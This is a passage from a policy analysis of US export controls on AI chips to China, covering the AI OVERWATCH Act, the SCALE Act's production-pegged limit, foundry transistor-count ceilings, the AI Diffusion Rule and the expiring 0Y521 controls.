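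The freeze seems mainly to stop the Bureau from narrowing the covered class. The class includes whatever the Bureau lists under its own export-control entry for AI chips, and the bill does not tie that entry to a date, so the Bureau could add chips by amending its regulation. It could not remove chips this way, because a chip with a TPP of 4,800 would still meet the figure in the statute. The bill does tie the TPP formula to a date, using the version in force on 1 January 2026. If TPP becomes as poor a measure as MTOPS did, the law would keep using it until Congress amended the definition.

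### The House version

The idea began in the House four weeks before the January rule. Members introduced an AI OVERWATCH Act there on 18 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence oversight of verified exports*. The bill would have let Congress block sales of the H200 and MI325X even if the administration had approved them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

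In June 2026 Representative Brian Mast offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has the same performance limits, date (1 January 2026) and procedure for changes as S. 4456. It also bars the Bureau from issuing a licence if Congress passes a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days. This gives Congress only a weak power to block sales, because the president can veto the resolution and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him.

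Mast's version also requires the Defense Department to report every year on how the Chinese military uses AI, including how it exploits American chips. GAO complained for years that nobody had collected this kind of evidence before raising the computer limits. But the amendment does not include the reports in the procedure for changing the cutoffs, so officials could receive one every year without changing the cutoffs of 4,800 and 21,000.

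### What manufacturers could plan for

Chip designers need to know the limit several years ahead, and sudden changes are expensive, as NVIDIA found with the H20. The Senate bill would be a clear improvement for them in one respect. A company would know before it began work that it could not sell China a new data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800, so it would not spend money on one, and the number would not change again for at least two years.

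The company would know much less about the chips it could still sell. Officials would decide on each licence separately, and general licences, which cover a whole class of sales, would be illegal. Congress would have 30 days to review each application, or 60 if it arrived during the summer. The government could presumably still send letters that add requirements for particular chips. After the 24 months, the minimum notice of a change would be 30 days, far less than it takes to design a chip.

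A fixed threshold does limited harm because the bill covers few countries. If the 4,800 threshold eventually covers very ordinary server chips, manufacturers will lose sales of those chips in China and the other listed countries, but not in Europe or India. American companies that meet security standards could operate covered chips in most other countries without a licence, provided that more than half of their total computing performance stays in the United States. That share will not need updating as hardware improves.

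The stronger objection is that the date test would cover ordinary server chips from the start. A fixed cutoff normally takes years to reach cheap hardware, but this bill would ban a successor to the L4 as soon as it came out. The Bureau could not relax that limit before the waiting period ended, even if Chinese factories were already making better chips in large numbers.

### Supporters, opponents and the defence bill

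Supporters want to protect the American lead in total computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the Senate bill, cites Lin Junyang, an AI leader at the Chinese company Alibaba, who said American computing resources may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours". It also argues that American companies should not have to queue behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. Lin's remark is evidence that the gap is large, but does not help to choose between a ceiling of 21,000 and one of 10,000 or 40,000. The argument about queues would lose its force if supply caught up with demand.

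The manufacturers have tried to stop the bill or soften it. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both companies were lobbying the White House in September. At a hearing in December, Banks told NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million opposing one of Banks's earlier bills and was now claiming to support it. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) also wanted the chip measures left out of the defence bill, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that leaving them out would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

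Much of the dispute depends on whether American sales slow China's own chip industry. If they do, a ban could speed up Chinese rivals. If China will build its own chips as fast as it can anyway, American sales only add to its computing power. S. 4456 would require the Commerce Department to answer this question in its strategy and to estimate Chinese chip production in 2026 and 2027. But the bill's limits would take effect before the department answered, and the bill does not tie them to its findings. The SCALE Act would base its limit on Chinese production.

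Senator Jim Banks announced on 14 July that the bill had gone into the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence act. According to *Tech* (2026), a news item on his website, this version shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. But the April text's ban on restricted chips is open-ended, and its only two-year period is the 24-month wait before the Bureau may change the limits. The 18 months may therefore be a shorter wait, after which the ban would continue until officials changed it, or a sunset clause, under which the ban would end unless Congress renewed it. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the bill as extending President Trump's existing prohibition "for 18 months", which sounds like a sunset clause. Faisal's "at least 18 months" fits a wait better. A company planning its products for 2028 would make very different decisions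 under the two readings.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, and says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and a third bill on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators expected to release the combined text within days. It still needed to pass both houses and be signed by the president, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more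 than half a century.

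## An annual limit pegged to Chinese production: the SCALE Act

The limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act stay the same whether or not Chinese chips improve. In April 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed the SCALE Act, which would tie the limit to Chinese production. The Commerce Department could approve a chip for sale to China only if it was at most slightly faster than the best chip China makes in large numbers, and the department would reset the limit every year.

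### American or Chinese chips as the yardstick

Before 2022, the United States measured its lead against its own technology. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described this policy as a "sliding scale" that required the country to stay only a couple of generations ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected that approach for advanced logic and memory chips and called for as large a lead as possible. The 4,800 TPP limit followed three weeks later.

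The sliding scale came back in July 2025, when the Trump administration let NVIDIA resume sales of the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chip. "I think fourth best is where we've come out," he said (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He also said that the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of what the Chinese could build so that they would keep buying American chips. These two standards allow the same chips only as long as American and Chinese technology improve at the same rate.

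The H20 that Lutnick was defending has a TPP of about 2,370. NVIDIA has since released the B300 and Rubin, and its fourth-fastest data-centre chip is now the H200, at 15,832. Taken literally, the "fourth best" rule would now allow China a chip nearly seven times as fast as it did in July 2025, regardless of any change in Chinese chip production.

Moolenaar raised this objection early, in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 July 2025. He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips that Chinese buyers could get at home in useful numbers, not with other American chips (House Select Committee on China, 2025). A second letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), dated 25 August, called this alternative the rolling technical threshold and rejected limits such as the fourth-best chip or half the performance of the leading one. A limit of half the TPP of the best NVIDIA chip would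 have been about 27,000 after the B300 came out that month. Now that Rubin is on sale, the limit would be 70,000, which is high enough to allow the B300 itself.

CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* gives a similar warning about the January 2026 rule on the H200. The rule has no sliding scale, but it allows older chips to go to China in proportion to American sales, and the paper argues that the same logic could later be applied to the Blackwell generation. It estimates that applying the same 50 percent ratio to the GB300, which is built on the B300, could allow 2.5 million of them into China in 2027. China would then install more than ten times as much AI computing power that year as it could from its own chips.

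Moolenaar did not want to stop sales altogether. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* reports that he accepted that H20 sales spread American technology and earned money for the next generation of chips. His threshold therefore allows sales of a chip slightly better than the Chinese one. The case for pegging the limit to Chinese chips is that it measures what the buyer gains, which can be a great deal even when the buyer remains far behind the best American chip.

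### How the bill sets the limit

H.R. 8306, the U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), works in five steps:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish metrics for AI hardware in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The metrics must cover processing power, link speed and memory. Congress receives anything secret in a classified annex.
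2. Within 90 days of each update to the metrics, they report to Congress on how many AI chips these countries make, own and can use remotely, how good the chips are, and how the total compares with American hardware.
3. Within a year of enactment, and at least annually after that, the Secretary sets an upper limit for a single chip. It may be no higher than 110 percent of the performance of the best Chinese chip in "sustained serial production" at a volume that could meet 25 percent of a year's demand from all buyers in the listed countries.
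4. Officials refuse every licence for a chip above the limit. If no Chinese chip passes the volume test, they refuse every licence.
5. For chips within the limit, officials presume that they will refuse if the sale would raise the listed countries' total AI hardware above 5 percent of the hardware in the United States.

The same limit applies to renting chips remotely. The 110 percent is a maximum, so the Secretary could set the limit at 90 or 50 percent. The bill also says that it does not direct the Secretary to approve any sale. The Entity List, which restricts sales to named foreign organisations, would still apply to chips within the limit.

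The bill would keep the fixed cutoff of 4,800 alongside the moving limit. It defines AI hardware mainly by the Bureau of Industry and Security's existing control entries, so the Bureau's fixed numbers would still determine which chips need a licence. The bill has no exemption of its own for gaming cards. The RTX 5090 now qualifies for a notification procedure, but under the bill its exporter would need a licence, and officials would have to refuse it in any year when no Chinese chip passed the volume test. The maximum performance allowed for export would follow Chinese production, while the fixed licensing cutoff would catch more ordinary cards as hardware improved.

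### What the limit would allow

If the best qualifying Chinese chip has a TPP of 12,000, the limit is at most 13,200, and the H200, at 15,832, is 20 percent above it. China would have to mass-produce a chip with a TPP of about 14,400 before an exporter could apply to sell the H200 there.

These numbers are close to the real ones. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives Huawei's Ascend 910C a TPP of 12,032, which would set the limit at 13,235. The table extends the calculation to Huawei's planned chips. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 8,000. It also reports that Huawei intends to double performance in each of the next two generations.

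| Chinese chip that sets the limit | TPP | Limit at 110% | H200 (15,832) | B200 (36,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, 2026 | 8,000 | 8,800 | Refused | Refused |
| Ascend 910C, 2025 | 12,032 | 13,235 | Refused | Refused |
| Ascend 960, planned for late 2027 | 16,000 | 17,600 | Licence possible | Refused |
| Ascend 970, planned for late 2028 | 32,000 | 35,200 | Licence possible | Refused |

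On this schedule, the H200 might become eligible in about 2029, once the 960 had reached volume production and been counted in an assessment. NVIDIA may have stopped making the H200 by then. The B200 would exceed even the limit based on the 970 by 2 percent. Unlike under a frontier-indexed cutoff, the date when an old flagship becomes eligible under this bill depends on Huawei's chip production.

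TPP is only one of the metrics, and the others could lead to a different decision. The 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes a second, so 110 percent of that is 3,520. The H20 has a fifth of the 910C's TPP but a bandwidth of 4,000, so officials would have to refuse it as well if each metric is a separate limit. The bill does not specify whether it is, or which chip is the "most capable" when one leads in arithmetic and another in memory. Huawei's chips already differ in this way, since the 910C has more TPP but less memory bandwidth than the 950DT, a version of the Ascend 950.

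The 10 percent margin may also be larger in practice than on paper. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as NVIDIA's H100, although it has 76 percent of the H100's TPP. An American chip at 13,235 TPP that performed as well per unit of TPP as the H100 would outperform the 910C by about 39 percent. The Secretary could correct for this by publishing a metric based on tests, but the bill does not require one.

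### Whether any Chinese chip would qualify

Probably no Chinese chip would have qualified in 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites estimates from the research firm IDC that suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China that year, including about 812,000 (20 percent) from Huawei. A single chip would have needed a volume of about 1 million to qualify, which is more than Huawei shipped across all types. Chinese companies together passed 40 percent, but the bill tests each chip separately.

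Shipments also understate demand when buyers cannot get all the chips they want. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. The bill also counts demand from any company, wherever it operates, in which people or firms from the listed countries hold more than 10 percent. Unmet demand and demand from these companies both raise the number of chips that 25 percent represents.

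For 2026, the limit could depend on whether chips that share a computing die count as one product. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units, comprising 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. If demand were still 4 million, which is surely too low, none of the three would reach the required 1 million alone. But the 950PR and the 950DT use the same die with different memory, and together they come to 1.07 million. If they counted as one product, officials would consider licences for chips with a TPP of up to 8,800 rather than refuse every licence.

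The bill also does not specify whether to measure demand in chips or computing power. If all Huawei's cards in 2025 had been 910Cs and all the others H20s, Huawei would have had 20 percent of the cards but about 56 percent of the total TPP. The real mix was more varied, but officials could still reach opposite results from the same shipment data.

The bill counts only chips designed by companies from the listed countries and "physically" fabricated in China. Epoch AI reports that a disassembled 910C contained computing dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies. If where the die was made determines whether a chip counts, such chips don't, and the 910C could drop out of the calculation altogether. The bill does not specify whether a chip with a Chinese die and foreign memory counts.

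The 25 percent threshold also makes the limit very sensitive to small changes in production. If a Chinese chip could meet 24 percent of demand, the limit would effectively stay at zero, but at 26 percent the rule would allow American chips 10 percent faster than the Chinese one. A graduated rule could avoid this jump by raising the permitted performance as Chinese output grows, for example from 50 percent of the Chinese chip's performance at low volume to 110 percent at high volume. It would still need the same uncertain data, but an error would matter less.

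The volume test also works against one of the bill's aims, crowding Chinese chips out of their home market. The bill forbids sales while China has no qualifying chip, which is when American products would face the least competition. Once a Chinese chip qualifies, American companies are allowed to compete with it. If they succeed and Huawei cuts production, its chip may fall below the 25 percent threshold, and American sales would have to stop again. In the 1990s, by contrast, American computer exports helped create the foreign availability that justified more exports.

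### A limit that is not supposed to fall

Under the bill, the upper limit may not be lower than in the preceding assessment period unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a reduction is needed to address a specific national security threat. This rule protects a manufacturer that has designed a product to fit the limit, but it conflicts with two other parts of the bill.

The first conflict is with the 110 percent maximum, and Huawei's product plans could lead to it. The Ascend 950 has about a third less TPP than the 910C. McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips in China, and Epoch AI thinks the company chose smaller dies because more of them come out without defects. If the 910C qualifies in the first year, it would set a limit of 13,235. If only the 950 qualifies in the second, a new calculation would give 8,800, but the protection against reductions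 would keep the limit at 13,235, which is 65 percent above the TPP of the best Chinese chip that then qualifies. Over time, the limit would follow the best chip that China had ever mass-produced.

The other conflict is with the rule that officials must refuse all licences when no chip qualifies. Suppose the 910C qualifies in the first year, but by the second year demand has doubled and no chip qualifies. The more natural reading is that the limit stays at 13,235 on paper while officials refuse every licence. They would not need to find a threat, because the number itself would not have changed. Another reading is that the old limit stays in force, because refusing every licence amounts to a reduction. The refusal rule would then matter only until the first Chinese chip had qualified, but the bill applies it "at the time of any assessment", which suggests that it can return in later years.

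That outcome is likely enough to matter because McGuire expects Chinese demand for AI computing to grow much faster than production. A chip could therefore lose its place even if its output rises every year.

A court might favour the first reading because "in no case" is strong language. Congress could settle the matter by stating in one sentence which provision prevails, or by letting a chip that qualifies keep its status for two or three years.

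### Depending on estimates

The August 2025 letter called for an annual assessment of Chinese production in which the intelligence agencies had medium or high confidence. The bill assigns the assessment to the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and does not specify a level of confidence.

Published estimates for 2025 suggest that high confidence would be hard to reach. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei would make up to 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Some of this gap may come from the difference between chips finished in China and dies made there, since TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Estimates for the whole industry also differ. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end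 cloud chips in 2026, up 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million cards, perhaps using a broader definition.

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers published two days before Moolenaar introduced the bill, supports pegging the limit to Chinese production but criticises his reliance on the intelligence agencies, which it says are not set up for this kind of commercial work. It also objects to updating the estimate only once a year, because officials would use any mistaken estimate to approve or block a year's orders, and the chips would remain in use long after the correction. It recommends using industry sources as well and deciding in advance which kind of error would be worse.

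That decision is difficult under the SCALE Act because no estimate of Chinese output is cautious for both the 25 percent test and the 5 percent cap. An estimate that is too high helps a Chinese chip pass the 25 percent test, which allows sales, but it also raises the estimate of China's total hardware, which brings the 5 percent cap closer and blocks them.

American chipmakers would gain from a high estimate of the best Chinese chip, much as computer companies gained from optimistic forecasts of ordinary machines in 2002. Publishing the metrics would let outsiders check some of the work, but the decisive evidence could be in the classified annex.

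Even if the estimates were accurate, the limit could lag Chinese production by about 15 months. If every step took the full time allowed, the first assessment would come 270 days after enactment and the first limit on day 365. A chip that reached the required volume just after that assessment would have to wait a year for the next one and would not affect the limit until day 730. The delay would hold back American sales while Chinese chips improved. This error is safer for security than setting the limit too high, but it costs manufacturers more.

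The bill is also unclear about how often assessments are due. The limit must change "not less than annually", but the assessment is due only after an "update" to the metrics, and the bill forbids changes to the metrics until 24 months after the first assessment. Assessments can be annual if an update means new data, but if it means a change to the metrics themselves, the Secretary could have to set the second year's limit from the first year's findings. The bill probably means new data, since its statement of policy refers to annual assessments.

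### Business stability and an annual number

The bill aims to give businesses stability, among other goals, through a "systematic and repeatable process". This addresses a complaint from ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute, that the government had penalised NVIDIA for designing products that complied with the rules by then changing those rules. Under the SCALE Act, a company would at least know what kind of evidence could move the limit, and the protection against reductions would matter more to the company than the annual increase.

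The limit would still be hard to predict over the years it takes to design a chip. A company would have to forecast which Chinese chip would be in mass production, how large Chinese demand would be and how American officials would estimate both. Huawei's published plans help, but the move from the 910C to the slower 950 shows that a new generation is not always faster. The bill also requires Commerce to give Congress 90 days' notice before changing a metric, but not before changing the limit.

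A company that guessed correctly might still have nothing to sell, because the bill copies the January rule's 50 percent quota. Few Americans would buy a chip designed to fall just under the Chinese limit, so the quota would allow almost no exports of it. That would leave exporters with chips that Americans had bought in large numbers and that were no more than 10 percent faster than China's best. As American customers move to newer generations, fewer chips in current production will meet both conditions.

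The 5 percent cap is stricter still. It requires the United States to have at least 20 times as much AI computing power as China. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much, which puts China at 8 to 11 percent of the American total. If that is right, China is already over the cap, and officials would presume refusal for every chip from the first day, whatever the limit on individual chips. Moolenaar's letter of August 2025 had proposed a cap of 10 percent.

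The cap could become less restrictive because it is tied to American hardware. If the United States adds chips much faster than China, the Chinese share will fall and leave room for sales. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. The bill pegs the quality of a chip to China but the total quantity to the United States, so the permitted quantity grows with American progress. Moolenaar objected to an American peg for quality for the same reason. He would presumably answer that a fixed ratio still lets the absolute gap widen. But a fixed ratio would also let China's total rise past the amount needed for any particular military use.

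Either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee could also block a change to the metrics by objecting in writing within the 90 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, so a court might well strike down a veto by a single committee.

### The wider dispute and the bill's prospects

Critics disagree about whether to allow any sales. CFR's article favours denying China all AI chips. McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind and poses no threat that would justify looser controls. If he is right, the SCALE Act would have much the same result as a ban, because it would allow few or no sales while Chinese production is weak. ITIF disagrees, arguing that cutting off American suppliers gives Chinese companies both the incentive and the customers to replace them.

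The argument for selling just above the Chinese level depends on Chinese buyers staying with American technology, which Tang and Tran (2026) doubt in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. They find no sign that the H200 decision has slowed China's effort to build its own chips, and cite reports that Beijing has made some imports conditional on buying domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. If the Chinese government manages imports this way, an American limit can cap what Chinese companies buy but cannot make them dependent on American technology. Tang and Tran also note that the United States has not decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or influence how it develops. Pegging the limit to Chinese production suits the first two aims better than the third.

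The bill has made little progress. It went to the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence Committees on 15 April, and AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced other export-control bills the following week, but PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* still shows this one at the committee stage. Moolenaar was promoting it in June as a "clear export control standard", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). House and Senate leaders agreed to include three chip bills in the defence act, according to Faisal, but this bill is not one of them. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

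The Commerce Department could adopt much of the idea without a new law. In letters in 2025, Moolenaar asked the department to set the threshold by regulation, using performance figures that the Bureau already collects. An administration could then correct the volume test or the treatment of reductions as soon as a problem appeared, and could drop the Chinese peg whenever it wanted to approve a faster chip.

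## Changes written in advance: stepped limits and expiry dates

Under the SCALE Act, officials would have to estimate Chinese production every year before they could move the limit. Drafters can avoid that work by writing later limits into the rule at the start, or by giving the rule an end date. American export law has examples of both, and in several recent cases the government changed its plans shortly before the scheduled date.

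### A transistor count for chip factories

Most chip designers pay a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips. The foundry cannot easily tell whether a customer's chip exceeds the 4,800 limit, because the customer may lie about its speed and the contract may forbid the foundry from studying the design. Another company often packages the chip, mounting one or more dies in a finished product, and this step can combine several modest dies into one powerful chip.

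In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its foundry due diligence rule in response. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one falls under the strictest AI chip limits. That includes the processors in most new phones and laptops. The Bureau provided three ways to rebut the presumption:

1. An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density. The first approved list had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Apple and MediaTek.
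2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that its transistor count is below a ceiling.
3. An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

Since 2023 the Bureau had treated more than 50 billion transistors, combined with high-bandwidth memory, as a warning sign. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, so it set the new ceiling at 30 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling is 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter".

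The schedule leaves out 2028. Under its literal text, a foundry could use this route for a chip with 33 billion transistors in 2027 and 2029, but not in 2028. The drafters almost certainly meant the 35 billion ceiling to last for two years, but manufacturers can plan around a schedule only if its text is exact. Another paragraph of the same note makes a worse error by applying the presumption to chips *below* the ceiling, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation applies it to chips above the ceiling. The Bureau reprinted the whole entry in February 2025 to correct a different error and left both passages unchanged.

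The Bureau chose transistor counts because foundries and packaging companies can check them. The foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 200 million, a die of 150 square millimetres counts as having 30 billion transistors, even if it actually has fewer. In a close case, the foundry can estimate the number from the design file instead.

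Manufacturers also found problems with this evidence. In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, asked the Bureau not to count "dummy" transistors, which compute nothing and are included on dies to make manufacturing more even. It also noted that the packaging company must give the foundry its attestation before the foundry ships the dies, and so must vouch for a product that does not exist yet. The association wanted no presumption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors.

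### How the steps compare with real chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain the size of the steps. A rise from 30 to 40 billion between 2025 and 2029 works out as:

(40/30)^(1/4) − 1 = 7.5 percent a year

At that rate the ceiling would double in about 9.6 years. Transistor counts published by Apple and NVIDIA have grown much faster:

| | First count | Last count | Growth per year |
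|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling without high-bandwidth memory | 30 billion (2025) | 40 billion (2029) | 7.5% |
| Apple's basic laptop chip, M1 to M4 | 16 billion (2020) | 28 billion (2024) | 17% |
| NVIDIA's flagship, A100 to Rubin | 54 billion (2020) | 336 billion (2026) | 33% |

Apple's chips are the better comparison because the higher steps are only for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Apple itself does not need the ceiling, since it is an approved designer and can state its chips' performance. The transistor count matters to companies that cannot do this, such as the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which announced a 3-nanometre phone processor with 19 billion transistors in May 2025.

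If the transistor counts of Xiaomi's processors grew by 17 percent a year, they would reach 30 billion in spring 2028 and 40 billion in early 2030. The steps would therefore keep ordinary phone chips under the ceiling for less than two extra years. On a literal reading, the missing year would also leave a 2028 model with 31 billion transistors above the ceiling until January 2029.

For AI chips, though, even a fixed transistor ceiling would become looser over time, because designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. A chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,800 at the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors, 5,900 at the H100's, and 12,500 at Rubin's. At 40 billion transistors, Rubin's ratio gives 16,700, which is more than the H100's TPP. Such a chip would still legally need a licence, since the transistor count only determines what the foundry has to assume, but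 a dishonest customer would find it easier to get one made.

The ceiling would have to rise to spare phone processors and fall to keep catching AI chips, and a single schedule cannot do both. The memory condition helps because the higher steps don't apply to chips with the fastest memory, but it doesn't address a chip with high-bandwidth memory and 29 billion transistors.

### The rule changed before the first step

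The ceiling was due to rise for the first time on 1 January 2027. On 19 November 2026, 43 days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to data centres also narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption. In its summary, the Bureau mentions no new transistor counts, but says that designers in places where AI chips need a licence will have fewer ways to rebut it. These places include China and, since the same rule, Singapore and Malaysia.

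The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that the Bureau sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the routes that remain depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

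The schedule still seems to be in place, but it no longer offers the same relief to some of the designers who most needed it. A Chinese company that began a 33-billion-transistor phone chip in early 2025, expecting to rely on the 2027 ceiling, had about six weeks to find out whether any route was still open to it. The company knew from the schedule what the ceiling would be, but the Bureau had made no promise about who could use it.

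The transistor count may soon matter more to small designers in allied countries. Under the original rule, designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries could vouch for their own chips until 13 April 2026, after which they would have to apply for approval. The Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications. A designer that applies can keep vouching for its chips for 180 days. One that misses the deadline will have to rely on the transistor count, and the ceiling on that count rises to 35 billion on 1 January 2027.

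### Allowances that grew by date

One day before the foundry rule, the Bureau published the much larger *AI Diffusion Rule*. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exceptions. Eighteen close allies faced few limits on quantity, while arms-embargoed countries such as China remained cut off. Most other countries received allowances measured in TPP.

These allowances covered 2025 to 2027, as PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* notes. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP over the three years, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate ceiling in each country where it built data centres. That ceiling rose on a schedule to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s.

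As with the data-centre total in the November 2026 rule, fewer of the faster chips would use up an allowance, and 790 million TPP would cover only about 5,600 Rubins. Leading AI supercomputers have been doubling in performance about every nine months, or roughly 16-fold in three years, so a country limited to a fixed total would have fallen far behind them. The rising company ceilings were meant for builders of large data centres, who needed to expand.

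With the steps, those builders knew their limits for three years, which is closer to the time it takes to plan a large data centre than the 30 days the Bureau usually gives. Officials also had to guess in January 2025 how much computing power would be safe at the end of 2027. For large American cloud companies, the rule instead set limits as shares, such as a maximum of 7 percent of a company's AI computing power in any one country of the middle group. The amount allowed under a share adjusts as the company grows, so officials don't have to forecast it.

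### An index set by published models

The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The control began at 10^26 training operations. It did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and it was not meant to apply to closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

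This second exclusion worked as an index. If a developer published a stronger open-weight model, weaker closed models would drop out of the control without an amendment. The reasoning resembles that of the SCALE Act, but an open-weight model is far easier to assess than a Chinese chip factory because American officials can download and test it. The index could only rise, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

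The index was weak because it relied on the word "powerful", which is hard to measure. Training computation gives a single number, but developers often keep it secret, and a newer model can do more with less of it. Test results are public, but one model may lead in programming and another in biology, so someone would have had to decide which tests counted. Any developer in the world could also have loosened the American control. For example, a Chinese company could have freed some American models for export by publishing a better one.

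Officials never had to settle these questions. When the rule came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the largest known training computation of any open-weight model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Models below the fixed cutoff of 10^26 were already exempt, so the index would have mattered only later.

### Eighteen months on paper

According to GAO, the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of its provisions until 15 May. On 13 May, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). Industry and several American allies had protested against the rule, and the new Trump administration promised a replacement.

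The formal rescission took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The unenforced text stayed in the regulations, and companies had to work out which parts still mattered by making what Pillsbury, a law firm, calls "risk-based decisions". Pillsbury also says that Senator Warren asked GAO to decide whether the May 2025 announcement itself counted as a rule.

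The confusion extended to older controls. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved an existing licence requirement, for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, to another part of the regulations. When enforcement of the rule ended, exporters asked whether this requirement had ended too. The Bureau had to issue guidance that it still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

In November 2026 the Bureau rescinded most of the rule, stating that it "has never been enforced". The Bureau removed the control on model weights and most of the licence exceptions. It kept an exception for companies that manufacture AI chips, and kept the rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

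The growing allowances therefore gave builders almost no usable notice, since a company that planned around them in January 2025 could rely on them for only four months. The political timing was a better guide to whether they would last, because the Bureau issued the rule in the last week of one administration and companies would have had to comply under the next.

### A control that ends after one year

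Unlike a step, an expiry date sets when a decision is due but leaves its content open. The clearest example in export control is the 0Y521 series, which the Bureau created in 2012 for new technologies that its permanent list does not cover. The Bureau can quickly add an item that would give a significant military or intelligence advantage, and exporters then need a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

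The listing lasts one year. The Bureau can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the international group that coordinates export rules for such items. Any further renewal requires a senior official to find that it serves national security or foreign policy. If the Bureau neither renews the listing nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item falls into the lowest category of control, where most sales need no licence.

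In January 2020 the Bureau used the series for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The control covered only software with a graphical interface for marking objects and several other specified features, which left out much of the software for analysing images. The Bureau renewed the listing in January 2021 and January 2022, extending it to January 2023. It then seems to have let the control lapse without replacing it with a permanent entry.

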